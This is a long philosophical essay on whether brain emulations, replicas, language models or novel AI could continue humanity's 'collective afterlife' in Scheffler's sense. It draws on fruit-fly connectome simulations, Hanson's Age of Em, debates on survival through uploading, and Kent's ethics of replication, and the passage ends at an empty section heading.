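# Uploads, Human-Derived Digital Minds and Novel AI as Heirs to Humanity's Collective Afterlife

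## The collective afterlife and the candidates for continuing it

The collective afterlife is the continued existence of other people after one's own death. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler gave the phrase this meaning in *The Afterlife* (2012) to distinguish it from the personal afterlife of religious tradition, in which the dead themselves live on. Scheffler does not believe in a personal afterlife, but he argues that the collective one matters more than people realise, because much of what they do seems worth doing to them only as long as they expect others to live on after them.

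Scheffler was thinking mainly of human beings. Other philosophers have since asked whether machines could take their place, and the idea also appears in public debate about AI. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which analyzes the reasoning behind opposed views of AI risk, includes four speakers who hold that machines can carry life from Earth, and the human legacy with it, into space. The possible successors range from a copy of somebody's brain to an AI that thinks like nothing on Earth, and a person might welcome the first as a successor but feel nothing about the second. To judge which of them, if any, could supply what future people now supply, we need to know what that is. Scheffler tries to find out by imagining that there will be no future people.

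### Doomsday and infertility

Scheffler asks readers to suppose they know that they will live a normal life span, but that a giant asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after they die. He admits that the case is crude and that nobody can check a guess about how people would react, but he thinks a few things are fairly clear. Most people would feel what he calls "profound dismay". Hardly anyone would say that the collision makes no difference because they will not be there to see it, or weigh the end of all love and friendship against the end of all torture before deciding whether to be upset. He concludes that people care about events they will never experience, and that this concern is not a calculation of the best consequences. He also finds it conservative, in the sense that valuing something nearly always involves wanting it to last.

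The dismay would affect people's work. A cure for cancer may be decades off, and its value lies in sparing a great many people over a long time, so the asteroid would make a researcher's success unlikely and remove most of the benefit. Engineers who make bridges safer against earthquakes and people trying to reform institutions would be in the same position. Novelists and composers tend to have some later audience in mind. Scheffler doubts that people would still want children, knowing that the children would outlive them by thirty days at most.

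Scheffler finds it surprising that a researcher will happily work on a cure she does not expect to live to see, even though the death of everyone else would spoil the project for her. This is his answer to the objection that his point is trivial because nobody pursues a goal they know to be out of reach.

Scheffler himself points out, though, that the doomsday scenario is a flawed test of what people need from the future. The asteroid kills everyone you love, which would be horrifying even if the rest of humanity survived, and that horror is strong enough to drown out any other reaction. So he turns to a second case, from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* (1992), in which human beings have become infertile. No one has been born for more than twenty-five years, and the last generation is slowly growing old. Everyone alive, including everyone you love, can live out a full life, but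 no one will live after them.

The people missing from this world were never conceived, so there is no one in particular to grieve for. Scheffler thinks the prospect is plainly still unbearable. If so, fear for one's family cannot be the explanation. In his 2013 newspaper essay *The Importance of the Afterlife. Seriously*, Scheffler writes that most of us go on believing in the value of our daily activities even though we know that we and everyone we love will die, but that many of those activities would seem pointless if we knew that no new people were coming. The case does not isolate this reaction perfectly because, as he concedes in the lectures, nations and traditions would also die out and their members would mourn them.

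James describes a world overcome by apathy. Her narrator, an Oxford don called Theo Faron, keeps up his books, music and wine, but the pleasure comes rarely and is hard to tell from pain. Even sex loses its appeal, so the government opens national pornography shops to revive interest. Scheffler does not need all of this to be right, but he takes from it the suggestion that people may understand even a good meal or a good novel as part of a human life, and a human life as having its place in a long chain of lives. If so, ending the chain might damage things that have no obvious connection with future generations.

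The infertility case is the more relevant one for questions about successors. No successor could do anything about the grief in the doomsday case, since even a thriving civilization of machines on Mars would not bring back your daughter. In the infertile world, the loss is that the next generations never exist, and it at least makes sense to ask whether something else could take their place.

Scheffler's scenario already includes machines of a sort. He gives the last generation "thoughtfully preprogrammed caregiver robots" to rule out the possibility that their despair is only worry about who will look after them when they are old. He finds it incredible that people would then face the end of humanity calmly. These robots are appliances, and though they might well keep running after the last patient died, it is hard to see how that would comfort anyone.

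### The afterlife conjecture

The *afterlife conjecture* is the claim that people in the infertile world would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities, become emotionally detached from them, and see less reason to engage in them. These effects match Scheffler's account of valuing. Someone who values a thing believes it is valuable, is open to feelings about how it fares, and treats it as a source of reasons for acting.

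After trying to make the conjecture plausible, Scheffler assumes it, and he claims to speak only for himself and anyone who shares his attitudes. He doesn't expect everything to lose its importance. Relief from severe pain would matter as much as ever, and friendship would probably keep much of its importance. Putting a hotel on a Monopoly square was already pointless, so it has no importance to lose. Some of his critics think that much more would keep its value. *Bootstrapping the Afterlife*, by Altshuler, reports that the philosophers Susan Wolf and Harry Frankfurt both doubt that creative work depends so heavily on posterity. Frankfurt thinks that a marvellous painting or string quartet could satisfy its maker enormously even if no one were left to admire it after doomsday. Altshuler sides with Scheffler on this point, because a person can still believe that philosophy is valuable and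 have no motive to write any more of it.

People need humanity to last a long time after them, but not forever. Scheffler cites the nine-year-old in Woody Allen's *Annie Hall* who refuses to do his homework because the universe is expanding, and observes that the scene is funny because the end is billions of years away. But people need humanity to actually last, and not just to believe that it will. Suppose the inhabitants of the infertile world could take a drug that made them falsely believe humanity would go on. Their projects would feel worthwhile again. But before taking the drug, they would not expect it to make their projects worthwhile, and they would not consider it as good as a real next generation. If that is right, any substitute for future generations must actually be a suitable successor. A machine that people mistook for one would only raise their spirits, as the drug does.

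### A personalized relation to the future

People would lose, among other things, what Scheffler calls a "personalized" relation to the future. Someone who dies leaving friends, children and colleagues behind can imagine that, if she were there after her death, she would resume those relationships and still have a place in the world. Scheffler compares this future to "a party one had to leave early", where the guests who stay on are people she knows. Cholbi (2015), in *Time, Value, and Collective Immortality*, lists the wish for this personalized relation as one of four features that Scheffler finds in the way people value things, alongside the three he draws from the doomsday case. Cholbi then argues that people who lacked all four would have at least as much reason to hope that humanity continues.

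Friends eventually die too, so over longer periods it is groups and traditions that connect a person to the future. Someone who belongs to a nation, or works within a tradition, can expect it to exist in two hundred years without any of its present members, and can think that if she came back she would be socially at home in it. She can also see herself as looking after values that will one day belong to someone else. It is hard to see how else she could be connected to distant generations, since, as Scheffler (2025) grants in *Meaning and Value Across the Generations*, we cannot in any straightforward sense form personal relationships with people who will live long after we are dead.

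None of this depends on having biological descendants. Children play a special part for those who have them, but Scheffler deliberately doesn't centre his argument on them, because other relationships can meet the same wish. He still holds this position in *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018). According to Crocker's *Is It Future Generations That Are Important?* (2021), Scheffler denies in that book that any particular family line matters, including one's own, and calls it reductionist to see our successors solely in terms of biological descent. He wants the whole chain of human generations to continue, with each producing the next "in the familiar way". Taken literally, that phrase would exclude every kind of machine.

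Scheffler refers to human beings almost throughout the lectures, and Srinivasan, in *After the Meteor Strike*, takes their subject to be the survival of the human species. In one long footnote, Scheffler considers whether the sudden emergence on earth of a new species of nonhuman person would restore our confidence in what we do if humans were about to disappear. He thinks it might provide some consolation, and that a lot would depend on what the newcomers were like and how their history was related to ours. He doubts that it would seem as good as our own survival, partly because he doubts that the newcomers would give us a personalized relation to the future. Shared values would not settle the matter for him either. He says it is important to us that human beings survive, even though we know that their values will change in ways we cannot foresee and would not always welcome.

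He offers this as a guess about an extremely hard question, and it concerns creatures that turn up out of nowhere. People would have built digital minds, however, and some of those minds would have learned a great deal from us, so they would have at least some of the shared history on which Scheffler says a lot would depend. The philosopher John Danaher, writing for the IEET, an institute for the ethics of emerging technology, widens the definition of the collective afterlife to cover any "human-like beings". One might also ask whether "we" could include some machines. Even the love of humanity may be directed at something less biological than it seems. The philosopher R. Jay Wallace says that people who love humanity love a species together with the cultural and personal meanings it has sustained over its history. A machine could share in those meanings without belonging to the species.

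### The candidates

Call any being that someone proposes as a continuer of the collective afterlife an *heir*, whether or not it deserves the title.

An *emulation*, or upload, is a computer process that reproduces the working of one particular brain. Its makers scan the brain and run a model of it on a computer. If the scan captures enough, the emulation should remember that person's childhood and get angry at the same things. A *replica* also acts like a particular person, but its makers work from letters, recordings and other traces instead of a brain scan, and build a system that behaves as those records suggest the person would. Lavazza and Vilaça also start from the outside when they propose that humanity be succeeded by humanoid robots that imitate our salient characteristics.

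Language models, the systems behind chatbots, also come from records, but from the writing of an enormous number of people, and they need not resemble anyone in particular. Emulations, replicas and AI systems trained on what human minds have produced are all *human-derived minds*. Humans also build *novel AI*, but it is not human-derived because its way of thinking is neither copied nor learned from human minds.

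Proposals do not always fit these categories. Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, imagines artificial creatures whose physical and psychological traits we choose, so they might be very like us or nothing like us. Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, describes beings that we construct, mainly robots, with a mix of human-like and non-human-like qualities.

A machine could fit any of these descriptions and still lack phenomenal consciousness, meaning subjective experience. A running emulation might have it, or perhaps no computer process would. Crocker thinks the appeal of an AI that preserved and extended our culture would depend almost entirely on whether one believes artificial consciousness is possible.

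### Three ways of following on

Heirs can be related to the people before them in more than one way, and even in ordinary inheritance an heir can have one of these relations without another. Suppose a violin maker dies and leaves a workshop.

Her son exists because of her. This is *causal descent*, and it holds even if he is an accountant with no ear for music. In the wider sense needed to include machines, a being has causal descent from humanity if humans, or things humans made, produced it.

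Her apprentice is not related to her, but after ten years at the next bench he taps a piece of spruce and listens to it as she did, and he has picked up her contempt for thick varnish. He has *psychological descent* from her because part of his character and some of his values come from hers. Memories can be inherited this way too, at least if emulation is possible.

Now suppose that both of them leave, and a stranger who trained abroad and has never heard of her rents the empty premises and makes violins there. The street still has a violin maker. This is *continuity of activities*, which means that pursuits people value, such as science, art or the care of others, carry on, whoever does them. If the stranger also finds a half-finished cello with her notes and decides to complete it, then something has passed from her to him. *Transmission* is this handing over of unfinished work and values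 to someone who takes them up.

Unlike the new species in Scheffler's footnote, all four candidates would have causal descent from humanity, since people would have made them or made the machines that made them. They would differ in psychological descent. An emulation would get more or less its whole mind from one person, and a replica would get as much of a person's character as the records show. A language model draws on millions of people without having lived any of their lives. A novel AI would have no psychological descent from us at all. Any of the four might carry on making violins or have no interest in them.

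## The fruit-fly brain models of 2026 and what a scan preserves

Nobody has emulated a human brain, so the idea that an emulation would get its whole mind from one person is still a prediction about what a scan would capture. The nearest thing to a test is work on the fruit fly, whose entire brain researchers have mapped down to the connections between single cells. In 2026 several groups ran those maps on computers and attached them to simulated bodies, and in March one company announced that it had uploaded a fly.

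Whether it had depends on what uploading requires. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, call a model a *simulation* if it gives the same outputs as the brain for the same inputs, however it produces them. An *emulation* must also reproduce the internal causes of those outputs, at some chosen level of detail. Their example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may pick up her style and opinions, but if you ask it about a childhood memory she never wrote down, it will probably make one up. An emulation would find the trace that the event left in her brain, or report that there was none. The diary model is a replica, and its psychological descent from her is limited to what she recorded in the diary.

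### From a brain to a running model

The scan destroys the brain. Researchers fix the dead tissue chemically, stain it with heavy metals, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick and photograph each section with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from one section to the next and marks the synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another. The software makes mistakes, so people have to check the results. This took 33 person-years for the first version of FlyWire, a map of a female fly's brain, according to *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026). The finished map has 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses.

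A map of this kind, called a *connectome*, amounts to a very large table in which the entry A<sub>ij</sub> is the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i, with a minus sign if j inhibits i. The table doesn't include how much current each synapse passes, how long the signal takes, or the electrical properties of the neurons. Modellers have to take these from other experiments or guess.

The simplest way to fill the gaps is to treat every neuron as a *leaky integrate-and-fire* unit. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, did this for the FlyWire brain. The voltage v of each neuron follows the equation

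dv/dt = (g − (v − V<sub>rest</sub>)) / T

where g is the input arriving from other neurons, V<sub>rest</sub> is a resting level of −52 millivolts and T sets how fast the voltage leaks back to it. At −45 millivolts the neuron fires and resets, and every neuron it connects to gets a push in proportion to the number of synapses between them. All the neurons share the same settings. The team had only one number to tune, the strength of a single synapse, and the connections never change.

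Even this crude model gets a surprising amount right, so a wiring map clearly preserves a good deal of what a fly does. When the team switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread through the network to a motor neuron that lifts the proboscis, the fly's feeding organ. This happened in every run with the real wiring, but in only one of 100 runs after the team randomly shuffled the connection strengths. Pugliese, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator for fly walking*, have since used the wiring of the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord, to find a three-neuron circuit that can produce a walking rhythm.

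### The Eon fly and its 91%

Eon Systems, the San Francisco company that announced the upload, gave Shiu's brain model a body. Its *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains the method. The body is NeuroMechFly, an existing simulation with 87 joints and a shape taken from an X-ray scan of a real fly. Events in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, activate the matching sensory neurons. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds, a few of its output neurons steer the body for the next 15, and the movement changes what the fly senses. In the company's video, the fly follows a taste trail towards some banana, stops to clean dust off its antennae, and eats.

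The brain model does less of this than a viewer would assume. More than 1,000 neurons run down from a fly's brain towards its body, and Eon reads only a handful, such as two for turning and another for forward speed. Separate controllers, already trained to imitate walking flies, produce the leg movements. Eon compares its few neurons to a car's steering wheel and pedals. Its engineers chose by hand how strongly each neuron affects the body, and they describe the activity in the visual system as "decorative" because it has little influence on what the fly does. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* points out that in a living fly some 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn such commands into steps, and the model contains none of them. You could replace the connectome with a three-line script (groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) and the video would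 look much the same.

Eon's chief executive nevertheless called the fly "a real uploaded animal" in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026). The same announcement credits it with "91% behavior accuracy", a figure that has spread widely. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), for instance, applies it to the simulated body's walking and grooming.

The 91% figure comes from Shiu and colleagues' October 2024 paper, which describes a brain model with no body. Of the 164 predictions they could check against experiments, such as which neurons respond to sugar and which make the proboscis extend, 91% matched the results. The figure therefore measures the accuracy of predictions about the circuits behind feeding and antenna-cleaning. Eon's technical account gives no comparable score for the fly in the video.

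Many of those predictions were also fairly easy. In one experiment, the team activated 106 types of neuron in living flies to see which would make the flies extend the proboscis. The model had predicted that 11 would and 95 would not, and it was right about 10 of the 11 and 91 of the 95. But most types have no effect on the proboscis, so answering "no effect" every time would have scored 87%. Excluding this experiment, Shiu and colleagues report 84% accuracy. That is still impressive for such a simple model, but it is far short of a fly that behaves 91% like the original.

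Shiu, who now works at Eon, told The Transmitter that the result is "not a full blown copy of a fly" (*‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*). He prefers to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

### A better map, and a great many games

FlyWire covers only the brain, which is partly why Eon had to improvise the connection to the body. In September 2026, *Cell* published a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord. The preprint, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025), reports 166,691 neurons, all from a single animal, according to Janelia Research Campus' *Male CNS Connectome*. A modeller can use this map to follow a signal from the eye to the motor neurons of a leg.

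The map was free to download, and within days people were using it to play video games. Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* (2026) describes a version of Doom in which each frame stimulates sensory neurons and damage to the player stimulates two dopamine cells, in the hope that the fly brain will learn from it. In another demonstration, Super Mario repeatedly bumps into walls. A third developer tried Pong, but the fly brain didn't learn, as Downes (2026) reports in *I Made a Real Fly Brain Play Pong. It Didn’t Learn*. Downes adds that fly brains may be incapable of learning Pong.

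Patrick Mineault, who writes about neuroscience and AI, enjoyed the demonstrations but insists that nobody has uploaded a fly. Most of those whose code he could find lack a full loop from sensation to movement. The developer of a simulated fly that plays the rhythm game Beat Saber admitted that it was overtrained on one track, fails on others and makes little use of visual input. Other projects add a flexible trained network on top of the connectome or train the connectome's own connections, which Mineault argues makes the fly's wiring irrelevant. At least one hobbyist has built a full loop. *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026) documents a simulated nervous system that receives input from a webcam and drives a small walking machine, whose motion sensors feed back into the simulated fly's sense of balance.

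Even a closed loop proves little if it contains a trained component. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) took the connectome of a nematode worm, which has 302 neurons and no legs, and fed it signals from a simulated fly body through random connections. They then trained an artificial network to turn the worm's motor activity into commands for the fly's legs. The simulated fly walks very much like a real one. They think a randomly wired network would have worked equally well in place of the worm's connectome, since all the learning happens in the artificial network.

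I can easily imagine the human version of this, in which a machine built around a scan of your late sister's brain talks and laughs like her, but the scan contributes nothing.

The obvious remedy is to check the model's neural activity as well as the body's movements. 许 (2026), in *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动*, a report in a Chinese science newspaper, describes a step in that direction, presented by Janelia researchers in November. They connected each of the fly's 96 leg muscles to the motor neurons that contract it, and thousands of bristles and other sensors to their sensory neurons. When they prompted the digital fly to walk left or right, a group of neurons running from the brain to the nerve cord showed activity like that seen in living flies making similar movements. This model also relies on machine learning, but matching neural activity is much harder to get from a worm than matching movement.

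### Memory without learning

Andregg concedes that the Eon fly has no *plasticity*, the capacity of connections to change with experience, and so cannot form long-term memories. This hardly matters for a fly in a video but would matter a great deal for an heir. Whether an heir could form new memories is a separate question from whether it would keep those the brain already had.

Neuroscientists generally think that the brain stores lasting memories largely in its connections and their strengths, so a good enough scan might contain them. But Shiu's model estimates strength by counting synapses, and nobody has shown that these counts are enough to recover what a particular fly had learned. One could test this by teaching a fly to avoid a smell, scanning it, and seeing whether the model avoids the smell too. Success at feeding and grooming doesn't answer the question, because those behaviours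 are largely innate. Fly brains are much alike from one animal to the next, as Mineault notes, and their wiring provides much of what the mammalian cortex has to learn, so the models have so far recovered mostly what any fly would have.

Psychological descent from a particular person also requires preserving what distinguishes that person from others. A scan of the violin maker that preserved only what she had in common with everyone else would still give us a human mind, which is valuable, but it would not be her mind because it would lack traits like her contempt for thick varnish.

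Suppose the scan did capture all of her, and the engineers ran it with fixed connections. She would remember her training and the half-finished cello, and might even carry on with it. But she would not remember tomorrow what she had carved today, and she could never get to know a new apprentice. Everything in her mind would have come from the original, yet she would make a poor successor, because Scheffler wants the people who follow us to take things further. Whether she would be the violin maker is a separate question. The problem would be subtler if the emulation could learn but its learning rules were wrong. It would start out as her and then change in ways that owed more to the engineers' guesses than to her character.

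Zanichelli and colleagues therefore require what they call a *minimal brain emulation* to have full plasticity, including the growth and pruning of connections. It must also have several kinds of cell, more detailed neurons and the chemical signalling that makes a hungry animal respond differently from a full one. A model with fixed connections is at the bottom of their plasticity scale, marked "pure simulation". Andregg prefers to describe different levels of upload. That is a reasonable way to describe progress, but as Preserving Hope replies, it would make Shiu's model a partial upload before Eon had done any work on it.

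### How far away a human brain is

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, very roughly a million times as many as a fly's. The largest piece that anyone has imaged finely enough to see synapses is about one cubic millimetre of cortex, less than a millionth of the whole. When Zanichelli and colleagues wrote, people had fully proofread 104 of the roughly 16,000 neurons identified in it. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that images of an entire human brain would fill 2 to 2.8 billion terabytes. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone mapping the complete male fruit fly brain*, from September 2026, describes a complete map of the human brain as not yet possible.

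The cost of mapping is falling fast, largely because AI now does most of the tracing. The first worm connectome cost around $16,500 per neuron, and recent work on zebrafish larvae has brought this down to about $100. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects about a dollar by 2030. At that price, mapping a human brain would cost about $86 billion.

Recording a brain's activity is harder than mapping its structure. No one has yet recorded the individual spikes of more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once, even in the worm, and physical limits restrict how much anyone can record in mammals. The makers of a human emulation would therefore have to infer how most of the person's neurons behaved from their structure, using rules worked out on small animals. The Eon fly already combines one fly's brain, a body modelled on another fly and a way of walking learned from recordings.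 A human emulation might likewise take its wiring from one person and much of its neurons' behaviour from other sources, so it would descend less purely from that person than the word "upload" suggests.

*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* says that emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade, at a cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* says that a human brain simulation is probably a few decades away. Faster AI research could shorten that wait, but researchers would still have to collect the missing recordings from living brains.

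## Hanson's society of emulated people

If researchers close those gaps, they could run an emulation that keeps a person's memories and goes on learning. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) tries to predict what would happen once such emulations, which he calls *ems*, became cheap. He assumes that each em has the mental habits and style of the person it came from, and that engineers understand brains too poorly to make more than limited changes to them. He then applies standard economics and other sciences to a world where workers can be copied as easily as files, usually assuming competitive markets with little regulation.

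Hanson assumed that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrived, but AI has already passed that point, while human emulation is probably still decades off. This makes *The Age of Em* doubtful as a forecast, but it is still an unusually full description of successors whose minds come more or less whole from human ones.

### Who gets copied

Hanson expects the first scans to destroy the brain and to be of people at the peak of their careers. He expects later scans to be of younger people, who learn better. A firm that wants ten thousand good lawyers can scan the best one and copy her. Each copy starts with exactly her memories and habits, then has its own experiences.

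Copying also removes most of the extra pay that talent normally earns. A brilliant surgeon earns a lot today partly because few people can do what she does. According to a passage from the book on Econlib, easy copying can make the most skilled emulations as plentiful as any others, so wages fall towards subsistence. Hanson thinks that by the time engineers have scanned about a thousand people who compete for jobs and found about a thousand useful tweaks, almost all wages will be within a factor of about four of the cost of hardware and utilities. An emulation slightly less productive than its rivals would then struggle to cover its own costs, and employers would have little reason to create it.

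Most wages go to the thousand most productive *clans*, each made up of all the copies of one original person and known by a single name, such as John. Hanson compares the members of these clans to today's billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists. He expects most of them to be married, religious, conscientious and agreeable, and to get up early, because he thinks these traits go with productivity.

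The emulations are poor only in the sense that they earn little more than it costs to run them. They need not feel hunger or pain, and they spend their free time in beautiful virtual worlds, though they have little of it because they work perhaps twelve hours of every day they experience. They typically run at about a thousand times human speed, so they live through nearly three years for each day that passes outside. Hanson calls an emulation at this speed a *kilo-em*. A physical body that felt natural for it to control would be a millimetre tall.

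*Spurs* do most of the work. An emulation makes these copies at the start of a working day, and they retire or end by the close of it. Many spurs do a single task lasting about an hour. They cut costs by a factor of two or three, but nobody gains lasting experience from their work. Hanson says that emulations would see a spur's end as choosing not to remember a part of themselves, rather than as death.

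Most emulations have a subjective age of fifty or more, when their productivity peaks. After a few centuries of experience they become too inflexible to compete with younger minds, and they retire to slow, cheap hardware, where they last as long as their civilization stays stable. Firms often copy whole teams together, and the members then end or retire together. Children are rare, and Hanson compares them to celebrities because many later copies will know the details of their lives.

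### Which pursuits survive

Hanson thinks emulated people would keep their humanity despite competition. The brain's complexity limits what engineers can alter, so emulations are unlikely to lose any major human capacity. They still want sex and form lasting couples, even though they don't need sex to reproduce. Their stories involve conflict and broken rules, are set in their ancestors' world, and have less death and fast action than our stories. Religion and ritual probably grow, perhaps with more group singing, and the traditional faiths have to work out what becomes of a copy's sins. Members of work teams swear at and tease each other when they are under pressure.

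Hanson expects other inclinations to weaken, probably including those toward art, sex and parenting. He also expects emulations to care less than we do about travel, leisure and variety. Crossing a city seems very slow to a kilo-em, and space travel hopelessly slow. Innovation still matters a great deal, but less than it does to us, because the economy grows more by adding hardware and workers.

The age of emulations might also be brief. Extrapolating from earlier eras, Hanson suggests that it could last only a year or two. For emulations running at a thousand times human speed, that would be one or two thousand years of experience, enough for several cohorts of workers to grow old and retire. Scheffler had no reason to say whether the long future that people need should be measured in calendar time or experienced time. The amount of life and work a period contains seems the better measure,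 and by that measure the era would be long. But that would be little comfort to biological humans, who could see the whole era begin and end within a couple of years.

### Whether the scanned person survives

Someone about to be scanned is likely to have a more personal worry. If the violin maker lets technicians slice up her brain, will she wake in the computer, or will someone else wake there with her memories?

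The answer may depend on the method. The philosopher David Chalmers (2014) describes several in *Mind Uploading*. In *destructive uploading*, technicians take the brain apart to scan it, then run a model built from the scan. In *gradual uploading*, tiny devices learn to imitate single neurons and replace them one at a time, until perhaps a computer has replaced the whole brain. *Non-destructive uploading* copies the brain and leaves it intact, which would require much finer imaging of living brains than is now possible.

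Chalmers bases an argument against survival on non-destructive uploading. In his example, a machine scans Dave without harming him. BioDave walks out of the laboratory, and DigiDave starts up in the computer. BioDave keeps Dave's possessions and friends, and it seems natural to say this is because he is Dave and DigiDave is not. But if DigiDave isn't Dave while the original body lives, it is hard to see how destroying that body could turn him into Dave. On this argument, destructive uploading kills Dave and leaves a digital twin.

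Gradual replacement, by contrast, suggests that a person could survive uploading. Suppose surgeons replace one per cent of Dave's brain with circuits that do the same job. Surely he survives. If they do this every month for a hundred months and he survives each step, he survives the whole process and ends up wholly digital. The surgeons could also work faster, finishing in hours, minutes or seconds. If the speed makes no difference in principle, then replacing the whole brain at once, which amounts to destructive uploading, should not kill him either.

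The two arguments cannot both be sound. A defender of survival can say that Dave branches in non-destructive uploading and survives as both BioDave and DigiDave, even though he can't be identical to both. A sceptic can reply that a person survives gradual uploading because of its intermediate stages, which a sudden replacement lacks. Chalmers leans towards survival but would hesitate before destructive uploading, and he is reasonably confident of survival only when uploading is gradual. Wiley and Koene (2015), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, argue that the two methods preserve identity equally well. A pessimist could agree that the methods are equivalent but conclude that both kill the person.

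Most respondents to a survey of people who work in biostasis, the preservation of the dead in the hope of reviving them, thought that emulation would count as revival. For *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) invited 46 practitioners to take part, and 22 did. The researchers asked whether the best possible emulation would be revival for the respondent, or for an acquaintance if the respondent had no interest in preservation. Thirteen people (59%) mostly or fully expected that it would be, with continuity of experience, and another three leaned that way, for a total of 73%. Five (23%) leaned against or rejected the idea, and one was unsure. On average, respondents gave a 62% chance that emulation would ever be technically able to revive anyone preserved by 2025.

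The sample is tiny, and McKenzie and colleagues warn of a selection effect, since people rarely make a career of preserving brains if they think revival is hopeless. They also cite a survey of philosophers on a related case, teletransportation, which 40% considered death and 35% survival. Asking the emulation wouldn't settle the matter either because, as one respondent pointed out, a faithful emulation of an enthusiast would by definition go on expressing enthusiasm.

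### Good heirs who are someone else

Much of this dispute doesn't matter for the collective afterlife, which never depended on anyone now alive surviving into it. If destructive uploading kills the violin maker, it still creates a new person who remembers the workshop, knows how to listen to a piece of spruce and wants to finish the cello. That person is about as good an heir as her work could have.

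Survival could even get in the way of new generations. Suppose that uploading does preserve people, and that the last generation in the infertile world uploads itself but never produces anybody new. Its members would have escaped death, but the next generations would still be missing. Hanson's society comes uncomfortably close to this, with so few children and so many minds over fifty. A new copy is a new individual in one sense, but it starts with opinions that somebody else formed over half a century.

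Emulations could also give us the personalized relation to the future that Scheffler doubted a new species would. If your closest colleague becomes an emulation, someone in that future will still know you. But differences in speed would strain the connection. If she runs as a kilo-em, at a thousand times human speed, she will live through more than eighty years in the month after your death, and by then she may think of you about as often as an old woman thinks of a friend from school.

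Critics who read drafts of Hanson's book asked why they should care about a future that did not centre on them or their children. Scheffler would reply that they already do. Hanson asks readers to try hard to see the emulations' world from the inside before disowning them, as parents should with a child whose values they dislike. Scheffler, who doesn't expect later generations to keep our values, would have some sympathy with this. Strange values alone don't disqualify an heir, but it is a more serious problem that these heirs would come from so few people.

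### A thousand people out of eight billion

Bryan Caplan, another economist, thinks selection undermines most of the detail in Hanson's portrait. On Econlib (2016), he asks why employers who copy only a tiny, hand-picked sample of humanity wouldn't choose "humble workaholics with minimal personal life" who serve without complaint. In another Econlib post (2016), he concludes that emulations would differ only modestly from other advanced AI, and that it is silly to discuss their love lives and religion. If he is right, the labour market would filter out much of what makes emulations attractive as heirs.

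Hanson's list of traits partly answers this. He expects the best workers to be married and religious because he thinks such people are more productive, and someone with no life outside work is not obviously the best colleague for two centuries. Caplan may still be right about what employers would want. But even his humble workaholic would be much more like us than a machine that wasn't modelled on a person, because he had a mother, knows what embarrassment is like and would understand most of our jokes.

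A stronger version of the objection is that an emulation can be close to one person without being close to humanity. A thousand clans drawn from eight billion people would represent one person in eight million, so almost nobody would have an emulation descended from them, even though each emulation would have the closest possible psychological descent from someone. Scheffler thinks groups and traditions connect people to the distant future, but a thousand star performers would carry few of the world's traditions and might not include a violin maker.

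Emulations could still learn her craft from books and recordings, which would be transmission and would not require anyone to scan her. But those Hanson describes work long hours and have a weaker taste for art, so they would have little motive to learn it.

A better defence is that Hanson's society is only one way to use the technology. He briefly considers variations in which laws restrict copying or many more clans can compete. He also says that strong global coordination could prevent the flood of copies, although it would need surveillance that is hard to manage. Selection is a strong objection to heirs chosen by a labour market, but a much weaker one to emulations that a community makes in order to have successors.

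### Copies that add little

Even a well-chosen thousand people would need copying to become a large population, and in *Replication Ethics* the physicist Adrian Kent (2019) doubts that copies count the way different people do. He imagines that Alice and other 21-year-olds are dying of a disease that has spared their brains, and that there is just enough time to scan them. Programmers can then run the same emulated life of Alice N times, or one life for each of N different people. Each life has the same value, V. If these values add up, both options are worth NV, and the programmers should copy Alice because that takes only one scan.

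Kent cannot shake the intuition that a billion identical Alices would be worse to create than a billion different individuals. He leaves open which of two views is right. *Replication futility* holds that running Alice's life again adds nothing, because the universe already contains it. *Replication inferiority* is the weaker view that the repeats add something, but less than different people would. It may also be unjust to give Alice many lives and everyone else none. Near-copies should add little as well, because Alice does not live a new life if one pixel in her visual field briefly changes shade.

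*The ethics of copying conscious states and the many worlds* offers another argument, that the number of physical copies of an experience cannot matter because it is not well defined. Kent raises a similar difficulty. If we imagine every wire of a computer divided lengthwise, it is hard to say whether the machine is running one Alice or several.

Kent's conclusions apply less directly to Hanson's society than they might seem to, because he designs his copies to stay identical for life. They run on sealed computers, with the same surroundings and even the same random numbers, and they never meet. Hanson's copies share a past and then diverge. Two Johns who separated forty years ago, one to manage a port and the other to write tax software, have led different lives. Spurs are much closer to Kent's case. If John makes five hundred spurs this morning and each spends an hour on much the same task,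 it is hard to believe that he has added five hundred lives to the world.

Kent is asking how much value lives have in themselves, whereas the afterlife conjecture is about what living people need from the future. Exact repetition seems even less useful to the living. Kent allows that one of his sealed computers might contain a whole community living through many generations. Suppose it runs the same emulated century ten times in a row. By the calendar, humanity has lasted another thousand years, but nobody in the tenth run gets further with any problem than somebody did in the first. A researcher who hopes that later people will build on her work gets only one century of progress from those thousand years.

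None of this justifies ranking existing people by how alike they seem. Kent warns that such arguments could become thinly disguised attempts to dehumanize a disfavoured group, and suggests treating any two living humans as infinitely different for practical purposes.

### Minds with backups

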